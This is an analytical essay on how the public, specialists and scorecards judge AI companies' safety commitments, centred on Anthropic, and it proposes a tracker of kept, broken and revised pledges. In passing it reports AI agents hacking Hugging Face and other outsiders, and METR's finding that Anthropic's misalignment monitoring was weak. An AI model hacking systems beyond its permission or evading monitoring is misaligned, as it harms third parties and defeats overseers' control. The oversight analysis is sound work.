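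Coxon's departure also reached the general public. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk after his post went viral, which the chief executives' calls for a slowdown then reinforced. Researchers had been giving similar warnings for years. A named person giving up a job is a simple and dramatic story, so the same habits of attention that lead people to overlook a policy revision can also lead them to notice the worry behind it. Readers of the story would have learned that an insider was alarmed, but probably not which clauses Anthropic had changed.

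Legislators seem to respond more to incidents than to policy texts. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, members of Congress demanded urgent action, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Legislators also hear directly from the companies. In the autumn somebody leaked a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz judged that the bill would override so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing.

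The company may be the specialists' most attentive audience. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's head of federal affairs publicly answered critics of the draft bill. Amodei conceded some mistakes a few days later. Specialists could therefore improve a company's conduct even if its customers never hear of them.

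Relying on specialists is also harder when they seem to disagree. The Future of Life Institute's index ranks Anthropic first, yet the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and president, Anthony Aguirre, both signed the CAIS statement that Anthropic isn't a safe company. The two positions are compatible, because the safest company in a group can still be dangerous. But a reader who saw only the ranking would probably think better of Anthropic than one who saw only the statement.

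### Whether companies that promise more get harsher verdicts

The bias might even be in the opposite direction. If people resent broken promises more than the absence of promises, a company with ambitious commitments could get a worse verdict than a rival that behaves the same but promised nothing.

CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using safety branding to try to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

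The signatories have little else in common. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said they all saw a threat in any company that comes to believe everyone benefits from its power. CAIS's own charges include the loss of the pause commitment and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

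Another signatory, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judged Anthropic by its leaders' own beliefs. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argued that if people think a technology could destroy humanity but choose to build it because they expect to do so more safely than others, they have an even greater duty to change the circumstances that made building it seem necessary.

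This group noticed what the public may have missed in February. The statement mentions the weakened pledges but not the refusal to drop the red lines. The word "quietly" is unfair to Anthropic on the pause commitment, which the company dropped openly, but it fits smaller changes such as removing the promise to budget for a pause.

The introduction to the statement also suggests that the signatories singled out Anthropic partly because of its promises. It acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but says that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Reviewers for the AI Safety Index gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, yet the coalition targeted Anthropic, which ranked highest.

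#### Research on hypocrisy

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jordan, Sommers and colleagues found that people judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied directly about their own behaviour, but were much more lenient towards those who condemned a practice and admitted doing it themselves. They concluded that people mainly object to the false impression a hypocrite gives.

There is similar evidence about companies. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, in *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), found that consumers saw more hypocrisy when a company stated its standards before the conduct that contradicted them than when it stated them afterwards. Janney and Gove (2011) found that when companies turned out to have backdated stock options, a good general reputation for social responsibility partly protected their share prices. But investors punished companies with a reputation for good corporate governance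 more severely, since backdating was a failure of governance.

On this evidence, Anthropic's reputation for safety might protect it in a dispute about copyright but hurt it in one about safety. Its openness about dropping the pause commitment should reduce the penalty, but its marketing could prolong it. Its president, Daniela Amodei, was still praising the company's "safety-first" culture at the Nasdaq on the day the shares launched.

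This is only an extrapolation, because nobody seems to have tested it on AI companies. A researcher could do so by showing all participants the same record of a company's conduct and telling only half of them what the company had promised.

The critics may also have a reason unrelated to hypocrisy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. METR had also just published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, which reporters contrasted with the chief executive's calls for restraint, as in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Someone who thinks Anthropic will build self-improving AI first would have grounds to single it out even if it had never promised anything.

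#### Anthropic's defence

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought to create a "race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. This was a general defence. Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, a month before the statement, was the most detailed answer to similar charges.

Calvin had listed nine criticisms. Amodei replied that four of them, including huge deals for computing power, were ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace. He defended version 3.0 of the scaling policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the other three better. One was a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. The company later walked the letter back.

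Amodei then gave his own list of decisions from the past year that involved sacrifices, including support for SB 53, strong filters against biological misuse, the Mythos delay and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. His list and Calvin's overlap very little. Even if both are accurate, a reader's verdict would depend on which list they saw first and how they weighed the items. Mowshowitz similarly writes that opinions of Anthropic depend on what people care about most and what they think would be sufficient.

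Penalising hypocrisy is a mistake when judging which company is most dangerous, because the same conduct should get the same verdict whatever each company promised. But someone deciding whose promises to trust should count it against a company if it made promises and then retreated from them. Mixing up the two questions also gives companies a reason to promise less, which would be a loss if CA23 is right that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

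The public could easily be too generous to Anthropic while some specialists are too harsh. These errors wouldn't cancel out, because different people make them.

### Whether voluntary promises are the right thing to judge

Another objection is that observers shouldn't study voluntary promises so closely. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that Anthropic's safety policies have always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current models. People have already misused Claude for fraud and attempts to create malware, and cybersecurity researchers say somebody used it to steal Mexican government data. In Khlaaf's view, the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" when it changed its policy in February, which would mean the public didn't lose much protection.

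The companies' patchy record on their White House pledges shows that promises are an imperfect guide to behaviour, and the public doesn't seem to want to rely on them. According to the Atlantic Council, 80% of US adults think the government should maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if this slows development.

For harms that are already happening, Khlaaf is probably right that it's better to judge companies by their conduct. For catastrophes, though, there may be no record of harm until it's too late, so outsiders have to look at precautions. They often can't observe these directly, but a written commitment at least gives them something to check. The law also depends partly on companies' promises, since SB 53 requires each large developer to write and follow its own framework.

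The objection also supports part of the case against public opinion. If voluntary promises don't matter, Anthropic's red lines matter no more than its pause commitment did, and people who admire the company for its red lines are judging it by the wrong thing. They could reply that Anthropic's refusal was conduct rather than just a promise, since the company lost a contract over it. But then they should pay as much attention to the rest of its conduct, including its work on military targeting and how fast it is developing new models.

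Landrith instead argues that private companies "can't be allowed to dictate terms to our military" at all, so the refusal should count against Anthropic. He asks whether the people who applauded it would also applaud Elon Musk for setting political limits on the use of his Starlink satellites in Ukraine. This is a good test of consistency, and some of Anthropic's admirers would probably fail it.

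Alexander answers that the restrictions were in the original contract, which the Pentagon had signed. In his view the military can reasonably reject such terms, but it should then buy from somebody else rather than threaten to destroy the supplier. That reply is strong when the military has other suppliers, but weaker when one company's product would be hard to replace, because a refusal then gives its executives real power over government policy. In February the Pentagon could switch to another model, but only with some trouble, so its situation was between the two.

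Democrats and Republicans took opposite sides over the same refusal. Salience can explain why both groups gave it so much weight, but not why one saw it as a virtue and the other as a fault. So a critic can show that someone gave the refusal too much weight without showing that their overall verdict should have been more or less favourable.

### Which premises hold, and for whom

Narrow attention describes the general public reasonably well but specialists poorly. Employees and investors can also find out much more if they want to. Even for the public, the evidence is mostly headlines and app figures. Nobody has published a systematic count of coverage or a survey of which commitments people know about.

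The claim that neglected commitments matter about as much as the ones that get attention is sound for anyone worried about catastrophic risk, because a pause commitment could apply to the most dangerous models a company ever builds. It is much less convincing for someone who mainly cares about fraud, surveillance or war, and it fails for anyone with good reason to think the company would never have kept the commitment.

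Customers' verdicts may plausibly depend on what they pay attention to, but product launches, party loyalty and dislike of OpenAI could explain much of the same behaviour. The case is even weaker for investors, who mainly judge returns, and for legislators, who have reacted most visibly to incidents.

The least supported premise is that learning about the neglected commitments would often change people's verdicts. The February figures did not include the kind of survey experiment needed to test it. Specialists already know most of the public record and still disagree about Anthropic, so better information might change many people's verdicts without bringing them into agreement.

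## What existing scorecards and trackers measure

Several groups collect information that most of the public lacks. Some publish scorecards, which periodically grade companies against a fixed list of criteria. Others keep trackers, which record commitments and their changes as they happen. These tools measure different things, so the same company can do well on one and badly on another.

### Whether companies kept their pledges

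Wang and colleagues asked whether sixteen companies had done what they promised the White House. They split the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company got a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met. The study didn't count news reports, leaks or any evidence from after 2024.

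OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%; the average was just over 50%. The six highest-scoring companies, each with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher. Apple signed in July 2024, only five months before the evidence cutoff.

The main weakness is that companies are marked as failing when they disclose nothing, even though only one of the eight commitments required them to report anything publicly. This matters most for model weight security, where the average score was 17% and eleven companies got zero. A company that guards its weights well has a good reason not to explain how, so a zero doesn't show that its security is poor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies could disclose more without harming their security. The yes-or-no scoring also gives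 a minimal programme the same point as an excellent one.

The study was a single exercise by researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, and it covers nothing that happened after 2024.

The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker (2025) had a narrower scope, grading sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments on the safety frameworks they owed by 10 February 2025. Ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, hadn't publicly fulfilled every component. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

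These grades seem to combine whether a company kept its promise with how strong its policy is. If ten companies fell short on at least one component, the other six presumably met every component, yet none of the six got an A. The Midas Project criticized every company's risk thresholds as vague, so it was apparently marking down weak policies as well as missing ones. A reader who sees only a C can't tell whether the company broke its promise or kept it with a weak policy.

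### How strong the written policies are

The most detailed study of scaling policies comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses what twelve companies' policies commit them to do, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. An earlier round of SaferAI's ratings also used 65 criteria. On its scale, 0% meant that a policy didn't mention a principle, and 100% meant exemplary measures (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025).

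Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many policies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard to say afterwards whether the company kept its commitment.

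Stelling and colleagues then estimated how well a company could score by copying its competitors. They combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion into one hypothetical policy, which scored 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a lot by adopting practices that other companies already use. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the hypothetical policy scored 75% and the median company 20%.

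The other 46 points are for things that no company fully commits to. The whole industry may be careless, or the standard may be too demanding for a young field. Stelling and colleagues allow for the second explanation, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. Anthropic's 34%, which would be a very poor exam mark, is about 63% of what the best existing practices would earn.

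SaferAI gives a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. The study's main weakness is that it grades documents, so a company could write an excellent policy, ignore it, and keep its score. The study also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, although SaferAI has since updated the ratings on its website.

METR's comparison of the twelve policies gives no scores, which avoids arguments about weights and leaves readers to decide which omissions matter.

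### How the AI Safety Index produces its grades

The Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the broadest aim, to assess how responsibly the leading companies develop and release their models. The institute's largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains. They used public documents, safety tests by other groups, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

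| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
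| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The letter grades depend partly on rounding. A B- is worth 2.7 and a C+ is worth 2.3. Anthropic got a C+ with 2.66, which is much closer to a B-, so the institute seems to round down. That would also explain why xAI failed with 0.65, when 0.7 is a D-. The index isn't entirely consistent, since its results chapter gives OpenAI a C+ for a 2.28 that is listed as a C in the table.

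Comparisons between editions also need care. Anthropic had a C+ in December 2025 and has one now, although it dropped its general pause commitment in between. One of the experts wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the index recommends reversing it. But the institute had also added two indicators and a new reviewer, and Anthropic may have improved elsewhere, so the unchanged grade doesn't show how much dropping the commitment counted against it.

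#### The new indicator on military use

One of the two new indicators covers military use, including the policies and safeguards that govern a company's defence work. The experts choose their own weights within each domain, but if they weighted all nine indicators in the "current harms" domain equally, military use would make up about 1.9% (1/54) of the overall grade.

If Anthropic's mark for military use fell from the highest possible, 4.3, to zero, its overall score would fall by 0.08 with equal weights. Its lead over OpenAI is 0.38, so it would lose first place only if the experts gave military use more than half the weight in its domain. Somebody who thinks military work is the most important issue therefore can't learn much from the overall ranking.

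The written comments are also uneven. According to the index, reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, criticising its "questionable military engagements", including the reported link to the Minab strike, and praising its red lines. Yet xAI has promised to deploy its models for the military "without ideological constraints", and OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral have sought defence work. The reviewers may have had good reasons to focus on the company with the most evidence against it. But the strike and the Pentagon dispute were also by far the most conspicuous military stories, and experts who choose their own weights can be subject to selective salience too.

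#### Objections to the index

The institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling poor safety from poor disclosure, though the survey helps a little. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing relates to internal use, and it admitted that the testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use". Other companies may also finish outside testing that late without disclosing it.

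Two of the ten indicators under "information sharing" measure cooperation with the institute's own projects. One records whether a company completed the survey, and the other whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it's safe. With equal weights, these two would count for 3.3% of the overall grade, more than military use does. Answering the survey gives the public useful information, but a company could oppose the ban and still be careful.

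Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A different panel could give every company a higher grade, but it's less clear that it would rank them differently. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers add the safety controls. That objection is fair for indicators like the one on protecting safeguards from being trained away, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since Meta has released weights and published one.

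### Who records changes as they happen

A scorecard published twice a year can miss a revision for months. The Midas Project therefore also runs Watchtower, a continuing record of changes to companies' safety policies. The group's monitoring helped expose cases such as xAI's honesty score and Anthropic's deleted page of White House pledges. Such a record shows what changed much sooner than a scorecard does, but a small group has to notice each change and work out whether it matters.

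AI Lab Watch shows how fragile such projects can be. Its creator, Zach Stein-Perlman, assessed in technical detail what the leading companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks. The site was last updated on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. His companion site on companies' safety claims stopped two weeks earlier. Neither site covers the dropped pause commitment or the Pentagon dispute. The institute still used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for its 2026 index, but had to add everything published since.

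Automated services are easier to keep running, but they track different things. ConductAtlas' *Policy Drift Analysis* lists three significant changes to Anthropic's policies in the eight months after March 2026, two of them to its privacy policy. It includes none of the four revisions Anthropic made to its scaling policy in the same period.

ConductAtlas also rates each change by its effect on consumers, which can be the opposite of its effect on safety. The one change it rated negative concerned acceptable use, where a new ban can be bad for customers who wanted to do what it prohibits but good for everyone else.

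### What METR could see from inside Anthropic

All of these instruments rely mainly on public information. METR has checked some of Anthropic's claims against material the company didn't publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions.

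The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), divides this argument into eight claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That reason becomes less reassuring as models improve. The reviewers gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

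Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The Future of Life Institute's experts couldn't have found this in public documents.

Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight", and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. The company could redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions at its request.

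Anthropic has since offered better terms. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. It also gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. But an evaluator that is free to publish its conclusions may still be unable to show the evidence, as the redactions in METR's acceleration assessment showed. METR was at least able to disclose that there were redactions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

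#### Whether METR is independent enough

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time, which a bank can't do to a government supervisor.

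METR refuses cash from AI companies for its services but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges says is worth millions of dollars. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the RAND money to reach METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

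These ties would probably disqualify a financial auditor. A month after Gyges wrote, however, METR published its harsh judgement of the risk report, so the ties haven't made it obviously deferential. Its lack of legal authority seems a more serious problem, because a company can tolerate criticism while it finds outside scrutiny useful and end the arrangement when it doesn't.

More access wouldn't solve everything either. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying and auditing companies is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Evaluators have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. An auditor can check whether Anthropic followed its procedure, but has to rely on judgement to decide whether the procedure was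 good enough.

### Comparing what they capture

The table shows what each instrument regularly covers. A dash means the instrument doesn't regularly cover the subject, although it may in individual cases.

| | Strength | Adherence | Changes over time | Usage policies | Military use | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | – | Yes, from companies' own publications | – | – | – | – |
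| AI Safety Index | Partly | Partly | Between editions | – | One indicator | Company structure only |
| Stelling and colleagues | Yes | – | Some revisions | – | – | – |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Partly | Yes, for one set of pledges | – | – | – | – |
| Watchtower | – | Individual cases | Yes | Some changes | – | – |
| AI Lab Watch | Partly | Partly | Until September 2025 | – | – | – |
| ConductAtlas | – | – | Yes, for consumer policies | Yes | – | – |
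| METR's reviews of Anthropic | – | Partly | Between reports | – | – | – |

Some of these sources aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, although the institute's own panel did the grading. If both rank Anthropic first for its policy, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same result from two separate investigations.

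#### Why the rankings differ

OpenAI leads the ranking based on the White House pledges, while Anthropic leads the AI Safety Index, the Seoul tracker and SaferAI's study. These results are compatible because the White House pledges cover many subjects, including watermarks and help with society's greatest challenges. A company that publishes something on each subject can score well without a strong policy on catastrophic risk.

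Meta's results vary the most. It was among the six companies that scored at least 60% on the White House pledges, but it fell short on the Seoul commitments and got a D+ in the index. Much of this variation comes from differences in scoring. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any sufficient public evidence, whereas the index's experts also judged quality and weighed harms such as Meta's record on child safety. Meta's zero for securing model weights is also hard to compare with other companies' scores because Meta has publicly released the weights of many of its models.

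Google's ratings show the difference between measuring a company's documents and measuring its practice. In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, Google scored 20%, slightly below Meta's 22%. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. The AI Safety Index also gives credit for research and testing, and Google scores well ahead of Meta on it. Readers can use SaferAI's ratings to decide which company's promises to rely on and the index to judge current practice.

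Other instruments do not cover companies' promises. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) describes a tracker of how models behave when they act as autonomous agents. The tracker found large differences in safety, with open-weight models faring worst. A company could rank first on such a measure without ever having made a promise.

### What none of them covers

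No scorecard or tracker systematically follows promises about money. The AI Safety Index assesses whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, which would capture part of OpenAI's restructuring. It has no indicator for who invests in a company or whether the company has changed its position on which investors are acceptable. Anthropic's decision to seek Gulf money could therefore leave every score in the table unchanged.

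Usage policies also get little attention. ConductAtlas records changes to them, but nobody regularly grades how strict they are or whether companies enforce them. When Anthropic dropped its ban on personalised election targeting in October, no scorecard had a criterion designed to detect such a change. Evidence collection for the index's Summer 2026 edition had also closed in June, so that edition couldn't include the election-targeting change, the September statements on pace, or version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy.

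The index's experts can grade what a company says about its military work, but they can't read its contracts. A service that compares old and new versions of a page can't detect a promise a company has let lapse.

Each scorecard or tracker uses its own list of commitments, such as eight pledges, twelve policies or the pages on one website. Nobody has counted all of a company's promises, so nobody can say what proportion it has kept. Most scorecards and trackers also don't distinguish between breaking a commitment and revising it. In the AI Safety Index, both could lower the same grade, so a reader can't tell whether a company broke its rules or openly rewrote them.

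### How the press used the July index

People could remember a company's single grade instead of its record, much as they might remember a headline pledge. Four reports on the Summer 2026 index suggest this happened only in part.

- Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, led with the failings of the whole industry. Its summary mentioned that Anthropic had scored highest.
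- Axios led with the companies' retreat from their safety pledges and gave the grades further down.
- eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* put the grade in its headline.
- Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, led with the bombed school in Minab.

Axios's story is the best evidence that a scorecard can correct selective salience. When it ran in July, Anthropic had dropped its general pause commitment more than four months earlier, and the competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google were over a year old. Changes that old would have been hard to present as news, but the index combined them into a single new finding about four companies, which gave a reporter a reason to write about them.

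The eWeek headline was accurate, but with ordinary rounding Anthropic would have received a B- and the headline would have been false, with no change in the company's conduct. The article itself gave context that the grade leaves out. It explained that some newer policies depend on what competitors do, and warned that the panel's concern about military work wasn't evidence that military use alone makes a model unsafe.

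Krishan called Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world" according to independent experts. That is a somewhat stronger claim than having the highest grade among nine companies, especially since the grade is a C+ and the company's mark for existential safety is a D+. He contrasted this description with the strike, so his readers did learn about Anthropic's military work, though through the most dramatic example. The headline omits the pause commitment.

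In the four articles, reporters looked beyond the overall grade and picked different details from the same document. The details in their headlines were ones the institute had already listed among its key findings. An indicator in the appendix, such as how a company protects whistleblowers, was much less likely to make a headline. These four articles can't show what most readers saw or remembered.

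The index may influence the companies more than the public. Max Tegmark told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and said that more than half of the companies now take part. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and xAI stopped answering the survey this year. But the index gives companies specific recommendations for improving their grades, while newspaper readers usually see just a letter grade and a ranking.

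## How a complete tracker of commitments could work

A tracker could cover all of a company's commitments, and separate the broken ones from the rewritten ones, if its staff gave each commitment its own entry and kept every version of its wording.

Political scientists already track governments' promises in a similar way. In 2011, a team at Université Laval in Quebec created Polimeter, an online tracker of Canadian election promises. The team marks each promise as kept, partly kept or in progress, broken, or not yet rated, and cites a public document or news report for every rating, as it explained in *Justin Trudeau’s promises, one year later* in Policy Options.

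The amount of work looks manageable. A team at Université Laval (2026) is tracking 440 promises that the Liberal Party made under Mark Carney, and ten AI companies with forty commitments each would need 400 entries. The AI tracker would need more upkeep, though, because companies can change their commitments. Anthropic revised its scaling policy five times in 2026, whereas a party can't rewrite its old manifesto.

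### Making an entry

Each entry covers one commitment by one company. The staff would make it in five steps:

1. Copy the exact text, with its source and date. Polimeter's researchers take promises only from official party documents, according to the CSDC, a Canadian research centre. That rule would miss what AI executives promise in interviews and memos, so an AI tracker should include those promises and label them as informal.
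2. Write down what triggers the commitment and who could verify it. It's best to do this before there is a dispute, when nobody has a stake in the answer.
3. Add every later wording below the old one, with its date, the direction of the change (weaker, stronger or only clearer) and how the company disclosed it.
4. Give each wording a status: kept, broken, revised, lapsed or cannot be determined.
5. Send the entry to the company and print its reply beside the status.

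A sixth status, "not yet due", would help with promises that have a future deadline or a condition that nothing has triggered.

When a company weakens a commitment, the tracker keeps the old wording in the entry, marked "revised", and gives the new wording its own status. The company can get credit for keeping the weaker promise, but readers can see that it used to promise more.

### Three entries

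Two of the three examples below, Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, are familiar. The third is a case where commitments were tightened. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord contained no dates, but in December the White House published some, including a deadline for hiring an outside auditor, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each of the six companies would get its own entry in the tracker, and the table shows Meta's.

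| | Weakening: Anthropic | Tightening: Meta | Disputed: OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (shortened) | "Pause the scaling" of models, or delay release, if required safeguards aren't ready | Hire an external auditor | Misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High for cybersecurity |
| Source and date | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0, September 2023 | White House accord, September 2026 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 |
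| Trigger | A model reaches a level whose safeguards aren't ready | None | A High rating for cybersecurity; OpenAI adds long-range autonomy |
| Who can verify it | Mostly Anthropic, which runs the tests | Anyone, if Meta names the auditor | Anyone can read the text, but OpenAI has most of the evidence on autonomy |
| Later wording | By version 2.2, interim measures come before a pause; version 3.0 keeps only a conditional promise to delay | Deadline of 31 December 2026 | System card of February 2026 explains the "intended meaning" |
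| Direction | Weaker | Stronger | Clearer, according to OpenAI; critics reject its reading |
| Disclosure | Announced | White House statement on X | Note in the system card on release day |
| Status | Revised | Not yet due | Cannot be determined |
| Company's reply | It can't commit alone while rivals are "blazing ahead" | None needed yet | "Confident in our compliance" |

For Anthropic's reply, Gallagher quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, from an interview with TIME. The company's early promise to budget for a pause would need a separate entry in the tracker because the company dropped it without noting the change in its changelog. If the two promises shared an entry, readers could easily assume that the company had announced both changes.

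Meta's new deadline is only a small improvement. The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish, so Meta could comply by signing a contract on 31 December.

The status of OpenAI's entry should change if a court or regulator settles the question. The staff could add a note that the critics probably have the better reading. But they also need a rule to stop companies from escaping a "broken" status by disputing it. A reasonable rule is to count a dispute only if the text could support the company's reading. OpenAI's defence would pass this test, but xAI's defence of its coding model would fail.

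### Why strength and adherence need separate scores

Suppose a company has 40 commitments. In one year it keeps 34, breaks 2 and weakens 4 before anything triggers them. It scores 34/40, or 85%, if the weakened commitments count against it, and 34/36, or 94%, if they are excluded. A rival with only five commitments, all as vague as "we take safety seriously", scores 100% by keeping them all.

For adherence, 94% is the better figure, because weakening a commitment isn't a breach. But a company can easily manipulate this score. If this company had also rewritten the two commitments it broke a day before it broke them, it would have scored 34/34, or 100%.

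The remedy is a separate strength score that falls whenever a company weakens something. A panel could rate how much the company's promises would constrain it on each of ten subjects, such as security, pausing, surveillance and funding, with up to ten points for each. The results might look like this:

| | Adherence | Strength in January | Strength in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 94% | 62 | 54 |
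| The company, if it had rewritten the two it broke | 100% | 62 | 49 |
| The rival | 100% | 6 | 6 |

Rating strength by subject also prevents a company from gaining points by splitting one promise into five. The tracker shouldn't combine the two scores, because people need the adherence score to decide whether to believe a company's next promise and the strength score to see what currently restrains the company.

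Experience with election promises shows how much counting rules matter. Justin Trudeau's last government kept 156 of its 354 promises, partly kept 113 and broke 85, according to Université Laval (2025). A newspaper could accurately report that it kept 44% of its promises, or that it at least partly kept 76%.

Whether promises are kept also depends on circumstances. Trudeau's first government broke 7% of its promises and his second broke 48%. Lisa Birch, who runs Polimeter, said the contrast showed the importance of context and pointed to a series of crises in the second term (Université Laval, 2021). AI companies also face different amounts of pressure, and a company whose promises have never been tested may score better than one that had to choose between a promise and a contract. The tracker should therefore also publish adherence for triggered commitments alone.

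A full count might improve some companies' reputations. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. It found that many parties that enter government are highly likely to fulfil their pledges, contrary to the common view of parties as promise breakers.

### Measuring selective salience

The same entries would make it possible to measure selective salience in the press. For each change or refusal, researchers would compare its share of news coverage with its share of importance, as rated by a panel. Here is an invented example with 1,000 articles about one company, each counted under the event it leads with:

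| Event | Articles | Share of coverage | Share of importance | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a military demand | 700 | 70% | 30% | +40 |
| Bans cruelty to its models | 200 | 20% | 5% | +15 |
| Drops its pause commitment | 80 | 8% | 45% | −37 |
| Allows personalised election messages | 20 | 2% | 20% | −18 |

To get a single figure, add up the gaps, ignoring the minus signs, and halve the total:

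(40 + 15 + 37 + 18) / 2 = 55

This means 55% of the articles would have to be about different events for coverage to match importance. A score of 0 would mean a perfect match.

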